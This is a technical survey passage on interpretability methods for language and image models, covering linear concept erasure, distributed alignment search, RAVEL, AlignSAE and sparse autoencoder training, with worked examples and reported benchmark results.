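Exact erasure can damage another concept. In the previous section's example, law (a) and formality (b) have a correlation of 0.8 and perpendicular directions u and v. The difference in means for law is 2u + 1.6v, so an exact eraser must remove the direction u + 0.8v, which has a component along v. The only combination of a and b that remains is b − 0.8a.

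| Text | Share of texts | Formality before erasure | What remains after erasing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about law | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Formal, other subject | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Informal, about law | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Informal, other subject | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The average for texts about law is (45 × 0.2 − 5 × 1.8) / 50 = 0, and the average for other subjects is also 0, so the erasure is exact. But nine texts in ten now have a formality signal of 0.2 instead of 1. With a noise variance of 0.04, accuracy on formality falls from almost 100% to about 80%. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on formality, an amnesic test will wrongly suggest that the model was using law.

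The erasure is also less complete than it looks. Among formal texts, those about law now score 0.2 and the others 1.8, so anyone who knows that a text is formal can still tell from its score whether it is about law.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the damage by also requiring that the covariance between the activations and another chosen label stay the same. In the example, this stretches the surviving coordinate but can't restore the lost one. They prove that if two projections erase the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after either one. Their method can still help when the later layers stay fixed, as in an amnesic test on a language model.

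### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

An erasure test checks what information remains in an activation outside a concept's directions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, also check the information inside those directions. They split the activation into the part inside the concept's subspace (the space its directions span) and the part outside it, then train probes on each part to detect the concept and a second concept.

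| Measure | What the probe predicts | Where | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | the concept | inside the subspace | accuracy | high |
| Leakage | the concept | outside | accuracy | low |
| Purity | the other concept | inside | error rate | high |
| Interference | the other concept | outside | error rate | low |

Interference here is an error rate after erasure, unlike the effective interference between latents defined in the first section. Leakage can't fall below the accuracy of guessing the most common class, and interference is best when it equals the error rate on the full activation.

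Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT activations for short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They used separate data to find the subspace, train the probes and test them.

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
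| Gender | Best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

(A few scores beat the "best possible" because probes with fewer inputs sometimes generalise better.)

Both methods find a gender subspace that predicts gender almost perfectly. But after the subspace found by logistic regression is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy, so that subspace is only one of several that can be used to predict gender. A claim about the geometry of one gender direction may therefore not hold for another that predicts gender equally well.

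Erasing gender barely affects profession, but erasing profession with LEACE raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender scores would not have revealed this overlap, because erasing the two gender classes removes only one dimension, while erasing the 28 professions removes many more. The gender subspace's perfect purity is unremarkable, since a single dimension can hardly distinguish 28 professions.

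A subspace that captures a concept in the examples it was fitted to may not capture it in new ones. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues fitted a subspace for speaker identity to 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Accuracy in identifying the new speakers was 49% from the subspace, compared with 80% from the full activation, and leakage was 54%. Fitting a 500-dimensional subspace to 1,172 speakers reduced leakage to 7%. But this larger subspace also contained much of the information about speech sounds. Predicting them from it gave an error of 30%, compared with 84% from a 100-dimensional subspace.

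These measures detect overlap only with the second concept the researcher chose, and in these experiments only overlap that a linear probe can pick up. They don't test whether the model uses either concept.

### Estimating correlated concepts together

A probe for one concept can succeed even if the model's activations depend only on another concept that is correlated with it. For example, if a component of the activations exactly follows the concept of law, and law has a correlation of 0.8 with formality, then formality alone explains 0.8² = 64% of the component's variance. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) therefore jointly estimates the contributions of all labelled concepts and of the outcome that the model predicts.

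Their method first finds the combination of activation coordinates and the combination of concepts that have the largest covariance with each other. It subtracts this pair from the data and repeats the search until a new pair adds very little. For each pair, it then regresses the activation component on the concepts, adding them one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight in the pair. Each concept is credited only with variance that the concepts before it left unexplained. In the example above, law gets 100% of the credit and formality gets none. The method also measures how much of a layer's variance the concepts leave unexplained.

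The order of entry matters because the data don't determine how to divide the variance that correlated concepts share. Rane and colleagues assign it to the dominant concept to reduce false alarms, but this can distort the result when neither concept dominates. For example, if a component is exactly the sum of law and formality, the first to enter gets 90% and the second 10%, although both contribute equally, and a small change in the sample could reverse the order. A near-zero score therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a concept if that concept correlates strongly with a high-scoring one.

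Rane and colleagues tested their joint method on image networks, first with simulated pictures for which they knew each concept's true contribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the joint method's scores grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

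In a second experiment, they added a microscope lens to some of the melanoma pictures used to test a skin-cancer classifier. The lens never appeared in the training pictures, so the classifier couldn't have learned to rely on it. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test pictures rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the probe scores reached 12%, but its share under the joint method stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

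The third experiment used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy. Separate probes found sex, body mass index and several other concepts, but the joint method attributed the output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. This drop supports the joint method's result.

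None of these experiments used a language model. The method is also linear and can't identify a concept that is missing from the list, although a large unexplained share may be a sign that one is missing. Because it analyses correlations without changing the activations, its results still need a test like the retraining on balanced data.

### When concepts are entangled in the world

Some concepts overlap in reality, but these checks count any overlap as a fault. Legal texts are more formal than most others, so an accurate representation of formality will also carry some information about law. Naowarat and colleagues acknowledge that low interference and high purity are unattainable if the concepts are fundamentally entangled. On this view, methods should not aim for complete separation, and a method that achieves it has distorted the activations.

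*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for linear methods. Suppose a score averages 1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, regardless of subject. If formality and legal subject matter have a correlation of 0.8, the score averages 0.8 for texts about law and −0.8 for the others. Exact erasure of law makes these two averages equal. The score must then either stop tracking formality or differ on average between legal texts and other texts of the same formality, as it did in the table above.

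They respond by removing only what the activations reveal about law beyond what formality already implies, rather than everything that predicts law. They compute the covariance between the activations and the law label separately for formal and informal texts, then erase the resulting directions. In the example, both covariances lie along u. Erasing u leaves formality at 1 and −1, and a person who knows only a text's formality can still guess with 90% accuracy whether it is about law.

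He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a collapsed lung, 39% showed a tube, compared with about 1% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Linear classifiers lost diagnostic accuracy under LEACE, and the conditional version recovered most of it. Within each diagnosis, the amount of information it left about the tube was within a preset margin of the amount LEACE left.

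Hiding law completely from linear classifiers requires ordinary erasure, which also damages formality. To find out whether the model represents law separately from formality, researchers should compare texts of equal formality. This comparison requires labels for both concepts and examples of all four combinations, so the proof does not cover nested pairs such as law and contract law.

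## Tying a concept to a subspace or a unit by training

A probe is trained only to predict a label, so it can rely on information that the model never uses. Other supervised methods use the model's output during training, or reserve a unit for the concept in advance. They need more preparation than a probe, and some search so flexibly that they can find structure the model doesn't have.

### Distributed alignment search

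Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from a causal variable, a quantity that the model may compute on the way to its answer. Take the country of a city named in the prompt:

1. Choose the variable and state how the output should depend on it. If the country changes from France to Japan, a question about the country should get the answer "Japan".
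2. Collect pairs of inputs. The base might be "Paris is in the country of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city".
3. Choose a layer, a token (such as the last token of the city's name) and a number of dimensions k.
4. Start with k random perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q.
5. Run the model on both inputs and replace the part of the base activation inside the subspace with the matching part of the source activation: x′ = x_base + QQᵀ(x_source − x_base).
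6. Let the model finish its computation from x′ and compare its answer with "Japan". Adjust Q by gradient descent to make that answer more likely, leaving the model's own weights alone.
7. Repeat over many pairs, then test the subspace on new ones. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The original version learns a full rotation of the activation space and swaps its first k coordinates, which comes to the same thing.

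Geiger and colleagues use a simple example to show why the rotation matters. Their network should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input's value from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case should change the answer to "true". Copying the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Copying the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

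The researcher still has to choose k, usually by trying several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace during training.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

A swap that changes the model's answer for Paris's country from "France" to "Japan" may also change its answers about Paris's other attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to measure this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, these are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

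Suppose the target attribute is country, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo. After the swap, a prompt about which country Paris is in should produce "Japan". The Cause score is the share of such tests that succeed. The prompt "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French". The Iso score is the share of tests in which a non-target attribute keeps its original value, averaged over those attributes.

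Ordinary DAS trains only for the first result. The multi-task version adds a penalty whenever the swap disturbs another attribute:

loss = error on the changed attribute + average error on the attributes that should stay the same

The table gives results for the country subspace in Llama 2 7B, tested on cities that were absent from training.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55 |
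| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 |

The multi-task version changes the country less often but disturbs the other attributes much less. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that it could not isolate country from language. The high Iso score does not rule this out, because it is an average over five attributes. If the other four never changed, the language could change in 86% of tests and the score would still be 82.7.

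All five supervised methods in the comparison had different training objectives, but they struggled with the same pairs, country with language and latitude with longitude. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. Later layers may compute the language partly from the country, in which case any change to the country will also affect the language. Depth also matters, since the multi-task version's Iso score for the country subspace rose from about 50 at layer 8 to 80 at layer 16.

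A method that leaves every activation unchanged has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score near 100, so the baseline average is about 50. Across all five entity types, multi-task DAS averaged 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new prompts. Ordinary DAS averaged 56.5 and 57.3, and the sparse autoencoder averaged 48.6 and 46.8, no better than the baseline. On new verbs, multi-task DAS changed the past tense in only 1.2% of tests, so it had learned mainly to avoid side effects.

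Country and continent are nested, so a perfect country swap would have to make the model place Paris in Japan and in Europe.

### Results from a wider benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on newer models and more tasks. Half of the RAVEL tests in this benchmark require a change and half require the answer to stay the same, so doing nothing again scores about 50. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

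| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Selected coordinates | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |

For the second and third rows, a training procedure learned which coordinates or latents to swap. DAS had the best average on almost every task, and the sparse autoencoders' latents were no better than the activation's plain coordinates. Only DAS could fit its directions to the variable, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't measure how well a sparse autoencoder finds concepts that nobody has listed.

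A low score can also mean that the hypothesis about the model is wrong. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. DAS reached only 54% in Llama 3.1 8B and was at chance, 31%, in Gemma 2 2B. The models may not use such a variable, or they may represent it nonlinearly, and DAS can't distinguish these explanations.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

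A concept bottleneck model has concepts built in during training, whereas DAS looks for a concept in a finished model. One layer of the bottleneck model has a unit for each concept on a list, training pushes each unit to match its label, and the final prediction can use only these units. For example, an image classifier might have to identify a bird from its units for beak shape and wing colour. A person can read the units, correct one and see how the prediction changes.

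Such a unit can match its label perfectly and still carry other information, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a unit for law outputs 0.95 for formal legal texts, 0.85 for informal legal texts and 0.05 for other texts. A threshold of 0.5 identifies every legal text, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 also gives the next layer information about formality. Correcting the unit by hand would then change that information too. One test is to replace the unit's values with zeros and ones. If the final predictions get worse, they depended on more than the label. A second test is to check whether the unit's value predicts formality among legal texts.

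Naowarat and colleagues would say that this unit has low purity. They use "leakage" for the reverse problem, where information about the concept remains outside its assigned place. Leakage arises when a model has free units beside the labelled ones. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-SAE* that a yes-or-no label describes a complex concept too poorly, so much of the concept's content ends up in the free units. Working with image models, they first train each concept unit to predict whether the concept is present and where it appears. They then train the free units on what the concept units fail to reconstruct. In a test with facial concepts, their concept units reconstructed faces better than backgrounds, while those of an earlier method reconstructed both about equally well. Their method relies on marking where a concept is in a picture, which has no obvious equivalent for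 a concept such as formality in text.

### Binding concepts to reserved latents

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, applied the idea of labelled and free units to a sparse autoencoder for a language model. The language model itself stays fixed. In the first stage, the autoencoder learns without labels to reconstruct activations. In the second, training ties each concept to a reserved latent, called a slot, using three additional objectives:

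- The slot for the labelled concept should be the most active slot.
- The slots should be uncorrelated with the free latents, so that the concept does not spread into them.
- The slots' values should help to predict the answer to the question.

The main test used GPT-2 (124 million parameters), fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were the attributes covered by the questions: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. At layer 6, with 10,000 free latents, the right slot was the most active one for every test question in familiar wording and 91% of those in new wording.

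Yang and colleagues also tested whether the slots control the answer. They took a question such as where a person went to college and added the direction of the birth date slot to the activation. The swap succeeded if the model then gave that person's correct birth date. The paper's abstract reports 94.8% success, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 84.7%, at intervention strength 2. Success was 54% at strength 1 and 23% at strength 10. In about three quarters of the failures at strength 2, the model still gave the right kind of answer, such as a wrong university when the target was the university.

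Leaving out one objective at a time showed that a version can succeed at labelling or control without succeeding at both. Each row shows results at the intervention strength that worked best for that version. Guessing would pick the right slot 17% of the time.

| Training | Right slot, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All objectives | 91% | 85% |
| Without binding to labels | 17% | 5% |
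| Without decorrelation from free latents | 69% | 5% |
| Without answer prediction | 17% | 72% |

Without decorrelation, the slots usually still identified the concept but could hardly change the answer. Without answer prediction, they identified the concept no better than guessing but still changed most answers, though only at strength 100. The answer objective also encourages a form of leakage, because to help predict a person's birth city, a slot's value must carry information about the city itself, beyond the fact that the question is about a birth city.

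The second test had 20 relations between 60 people and required two steps, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right slot was the most active at both steps in every case, yet swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, compared with at most about 2.7% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second step depends on information at many earlier tokens, which a change at one token can't redirect. They also tied 91 relations from a public database to slots. The right slot was the most active for 98.7% of training examples and 75.7% of new ones, but they report no swaps for this larger set.

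These settings are far narrower than ordinary language use. The model had been fine-tuned on the same template-based biographies, and every question was about one listed attribute. The attributes were also independent of one another, except for employer and work city, which were linked because each company had a fixed headquarters. The results therefore provide little evidence about concepts that are correlated in ordinary text.

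### Learning from differences between texts

Sparse shift autoencoders need no labels saying which concept changed. They train on the difference between the activations of two texts instead of on single activations. As with matched pairs, whatever the texts share cancels out:

x₂ − x₁ = W(z₂ − z₁)

Two long passages may each contain dozens of concepts but differ in only one or two.

The example of law and formality shows why this helps. Without noise, every activation is one of u + v, u − v, −u + v and −u − v. Describing an activation takes both u and v, but only one of the mixtures u + v and u − v. A method that optimises for sparse descriptions will therefore choose the mixtures. If two texts differ only in law, however, their activations differ by 2u, and describing that difference takes only u but both mixtures. Optimising for sparsity on such differences therefore favours the right directions,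 u and v.

A representation is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, here up to the order and scale of the latents. Mueller and colleagues, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, cite a proof by Joshi and colleagues (2025) that sparse representations of shifts are identifiable, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. The reasoning depends on several conditions:

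- The activations must depend linearly on the concepts that change.
- The directions of those concepts must be linearly independent, so there can't be more changing concepts than dimensions.
- For any two concepts, some pairs of texts must change the first without the second, and others the second without the first.
- When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes must vary independently enough that a mixture can't pass for one concept.
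- The learned description must be as sparse as the true changes.

The third condition fails if law and formality always change together. A nested pair such as law and contract law can satisfy it, given the same comparisons that separate the two concepts for a probe.

In experiments with generated sentences, Mueller and colleagues measured how strongly each concept correlated with its best-matching latent. Sparse shift autoencoders did best or nearly best among the autoencoders trained on these sentences. Their scores stayed steady, though well short of perfect, as the correlation between a sentiment and a subject area rose to 1. Labelled probes did better up to a correlation of about 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the two concepts always vary together and no method can separate them without outside assumptions, so the steady scores don't show that sparse shift autoencoders can.

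### Costs of supervision

All these methods except sparse shift autoencoders need a list of concepts before training starts. A concept missing from the list gets no subspace or slot of its own, and its information may end up in the subspace or slot of a related concept. DAS also requires the right answer for every swap, which is easy to determine for the country of a city but hard for the tone of an essay. Sparse shift autoencoders need suitable pairs instead of labels, and someone still has to work out what each latent means.

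The more serious risk is that a flexible search creates the structure it appears to find. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which solved the task only at chance level. The search also did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small. Its accuracy rose as the hidden layer grew far beyond the 16 numbers in the input, because a random network that large contains some directions that happen to change the output in the desired way.

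Nonlinear versions of DAS raise the same concern. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two such versions, which raised the average score for country in Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70. They warn that such a flexible mapping can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, much as a large probe can memorise random labels. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one.

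Even a subspace with a perfect score may not represent the concept it was tested for. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that behaved in every test like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside that subspace found separate parts for the two words, and swapping those parts had the predicted effect about 98% of the time. This suggests that the subspace held the two words rather than their relation, which the model could compute later.

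Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AlignSAE's match between concepts and slots results from training and need not reflect how the model organises the information. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model gives a baseline for what flexibility alone can achieve.

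## Finding unknown concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Most of the methods described above need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of directions, usually with several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into m latent values. The decoder turns those values back into an approximation of x:

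z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc detects one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. The biases b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The function σ sets most values to zero. In the original design it is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent. Without some constraint on sparsity, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations well without separating the concepts in them.

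This example uses an activation x = (3.4, 3.7) and four latents. For simplicity, all biases are zero and each encoder row equals its latent's direction, so each value before σ is the projection of x onto that direction. TopK and JumpReLU are two replacements for ReLU.

| Latent | Direction | Before σ | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
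| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | | | (6.4, 7.7) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

With ReLU, three overlapping directions add up to about twice the activation. With the other two functions, only latent 3 stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (0.4, −0.3), and its squared length is 0.25.

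A trained ReLU autoencoder could set latents 1 and 2 to zero here by learning biases of −4. But those biases would also subtract 4 from the two latents' values on texts where they should be active. The L1 penalty lowers values further. With λ = 1, keeping latent 3 at 5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 5 = 5.25. Lowering it to 4.5 doubles the reconstruction error to 0.5 but reduces the loss to 5.0, so training lowers the value even though the reconstruction gets worse. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) calls this shrinkage bias.

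### What the variants change

TopK keeps only the k largest latent values on each token, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Every token then gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or the key word of a legal argument.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens by ranking values across a whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and k = 64, it keeps the 262,144 largest values, so one token might have 30 active latents and another 100. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

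JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Training penalizes the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty's exact gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, and training has to use an approximate gradient.

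Matryoshka training changes the loss and works with any of these functions. It requires the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation without the others, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

Here x̂₁ uses only the first m₁ latents and x̂₂ only the first m₂. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so they tend to learn common, general concepts. This is meant to stop narrow latents from taking over parts of broader ones.

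### From a one-layer model to public suites

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a single neuron might respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract more interpretable units from a one-layer model. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 such units. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

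In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4 the same year. One latent in Claude responded to sycophantic praise, such as calling someone "a generous and gracious man".

Few people now need to train an autoencoder from scratch. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, does the same for seven Qwen models. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page has short code for loading an autoencoder with the SAELens library. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is an online demo for exploring latents in the largest Gemma 3 model. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research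 on such tools.

The table compares the two suites with the smaller research autoencoders that Delisle and Tan (2026) trained in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 270M to 27B | 1.7B to 35B | 70M to 70B |
| Layers | all | all | usually the middle one |
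| Latents | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 to 128,000 | 2,048 to 32,768 |
| L0 | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 | 64 |
| Type | JumpReLU, Matryoshka | TopK | TopK |

### Training an autoencoder

The training text should resemble the text in which the researcher hopes to find concepts. McDougall and colleagues used text like Gemma's own training data. For the chat versions, they then continued training the autoencoders on the models' replies to real users' prompts. Alibaba Cloud reports training Qwen-Scope on 500 million tokens. Delisle and Tan used only 5 million, in 20,000 batches of 4,096, so they trained on each activation about 16 times. The size of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. McDougall and colleagues therefore divide them by a constant that makes their mean squared length 1, so that the same training settings work at every layer.

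Without labels, researchers can't choose a layer by comparing accuracy, as they would for a probe. The middle layer is a common default. Gemma Scope 2 offers its widest choice of autoencoders at four depths, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model.

In Gemma 3 1B, adding latents or raising L0 improved reconstruction and had little effect on how well the latents could be described. But a larger dictionary takes more compute to train and more work to label, and it tends to split concepts into narrower ones. Qwen-Scope's usual setting of 16 latents per dimension with an L0 of 50 or 100 is a reasonable start. It is worth checking whether an interesting latent also appears at another width or L0.

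Training usually starts with random directions of length one and an encoder copied from the decoder. After each step, the directions are rescaled to length one. Otherwise, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could halve every latent value and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the latents sparser. McDougall and colleagues also raise the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

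### Inspecting the result

A dead latent is never or almost never active. It gets no gradient, so it can't recover without help. Qwen-Scope adds an extra loss, with a weight of 1/32, that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones failed to reconstruct. Almost no dead latents were left at the end of training. The opposite fault is a latent that is active on so many tokens that it is hard to describe. Gemma Scope 2 adds a penalty that can eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

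The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always predicting the mean gives an FVU of 1. A second measure is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when x̂ replaces x. A small reconstruction error can still raise this loss a lot if it lies along a direction that later layers depend on.

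Some of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is systematic. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) found that much of the error can be predicted linearly from the activation, and that autoencoders of different widths and sparsities reconstruct largely the same tokens badly. A larger dictionary may therefore not recover what a smaller one missed.

### Massive activations

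In many models, a few tokens, often including the first in a text, have very large values in a few coordinates. These massive activations help direct attention. Because of them, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. Delisle and Tan show that this distorts both the reconstruction score and the ranking of latents by importance.

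Suppose PC1 holds 99% of the variance, and an autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. Its FVU is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, so it appears to explain 99.7% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The ranking goes wrong because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are. For example, if an activation has a component of 10 along PC1, the horizontal axis, one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and values of 8.33 each also reconstruct it, because their vertical parts cancel. If both solutions fit within k, TopK does not favor either, and different random starts lead to different solutions. Removing one latent of the pair leaves a reconstruction of (5, ±6.67),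 which has a large vertical error. The latent therefore seems very important to the model, although a different random start might not have produced it.

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. For each of the top 50, they checked whether a second training run had produced a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 that had a match.

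| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 97 |

The L1 penalty helps because it is lower for the single latent (10) than for the pair (16.7). The same penalty that causes shrinkage therefore also makes the solution more stable.

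To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component before training and add it back after decoding. In the affected models, this raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. With an existing autoencoder, it is enough to rank only the latents whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01. Dropping the first token also solves the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1's share falls from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7%.

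The public suites are affected too. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside PC1 is about twice the total FVU. In Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the total, but the two are nearly equal when the most extreme activations are excluded. Those activations were also excluded in training, so users of Qwen-Scope should filter theirs the same way. None of these remedies makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Even with PC1 removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run.

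### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a different decomposition, based on a theory of what the values should mean. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate the text. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token has activations of the form

x ≈ A · (log-probability of each concept value, given the text) + b

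One of the theorem's conditions is that the text almost completely determines its concepts. The theorem is about the activations from which the model directly computes its prediction, so it does not necessarily apply to middle layers.

If the theory is right and the values are log-probabilities, penalising the values themselves is a mistake, because pushing them towards zero would push every concept towards being present. A concept that is certainly present has a log-probability of 0, while one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6. Concept Component Analysis therefore drops ReLU and applies the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the values, which behaves more like a probability.

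Liu and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts, using pairs of texts that differed in only one concept. They trained a linear classifier for each concept and compared its output with the values each method had learned without labels. The average correlation was about 0.70–0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60–0.70 for three kinds of sparse autoencoder. The test somewhat favours their method, because a linear classifier's output varies across all texts, while an autoencoder's latent is zero on most of them. In 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of the eight datasets that tested changes in the data.

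### Labelling the latents

Whichever decomposition is used, its units have no names, and there are far too many to inspect by hand. The usual procedure has one language model write the labels and another test them:

1. Run the autoencoder over a large collection of text and save the passages on which each latent is most active.
2. Mark the activating tokens, and ask a language model what the passages have in common.
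3. Give a second model this description and a shuffled mix of new passages, some of which activate the latent. Ask it to pick them out.
4. Compare its answers with the latent's real values.

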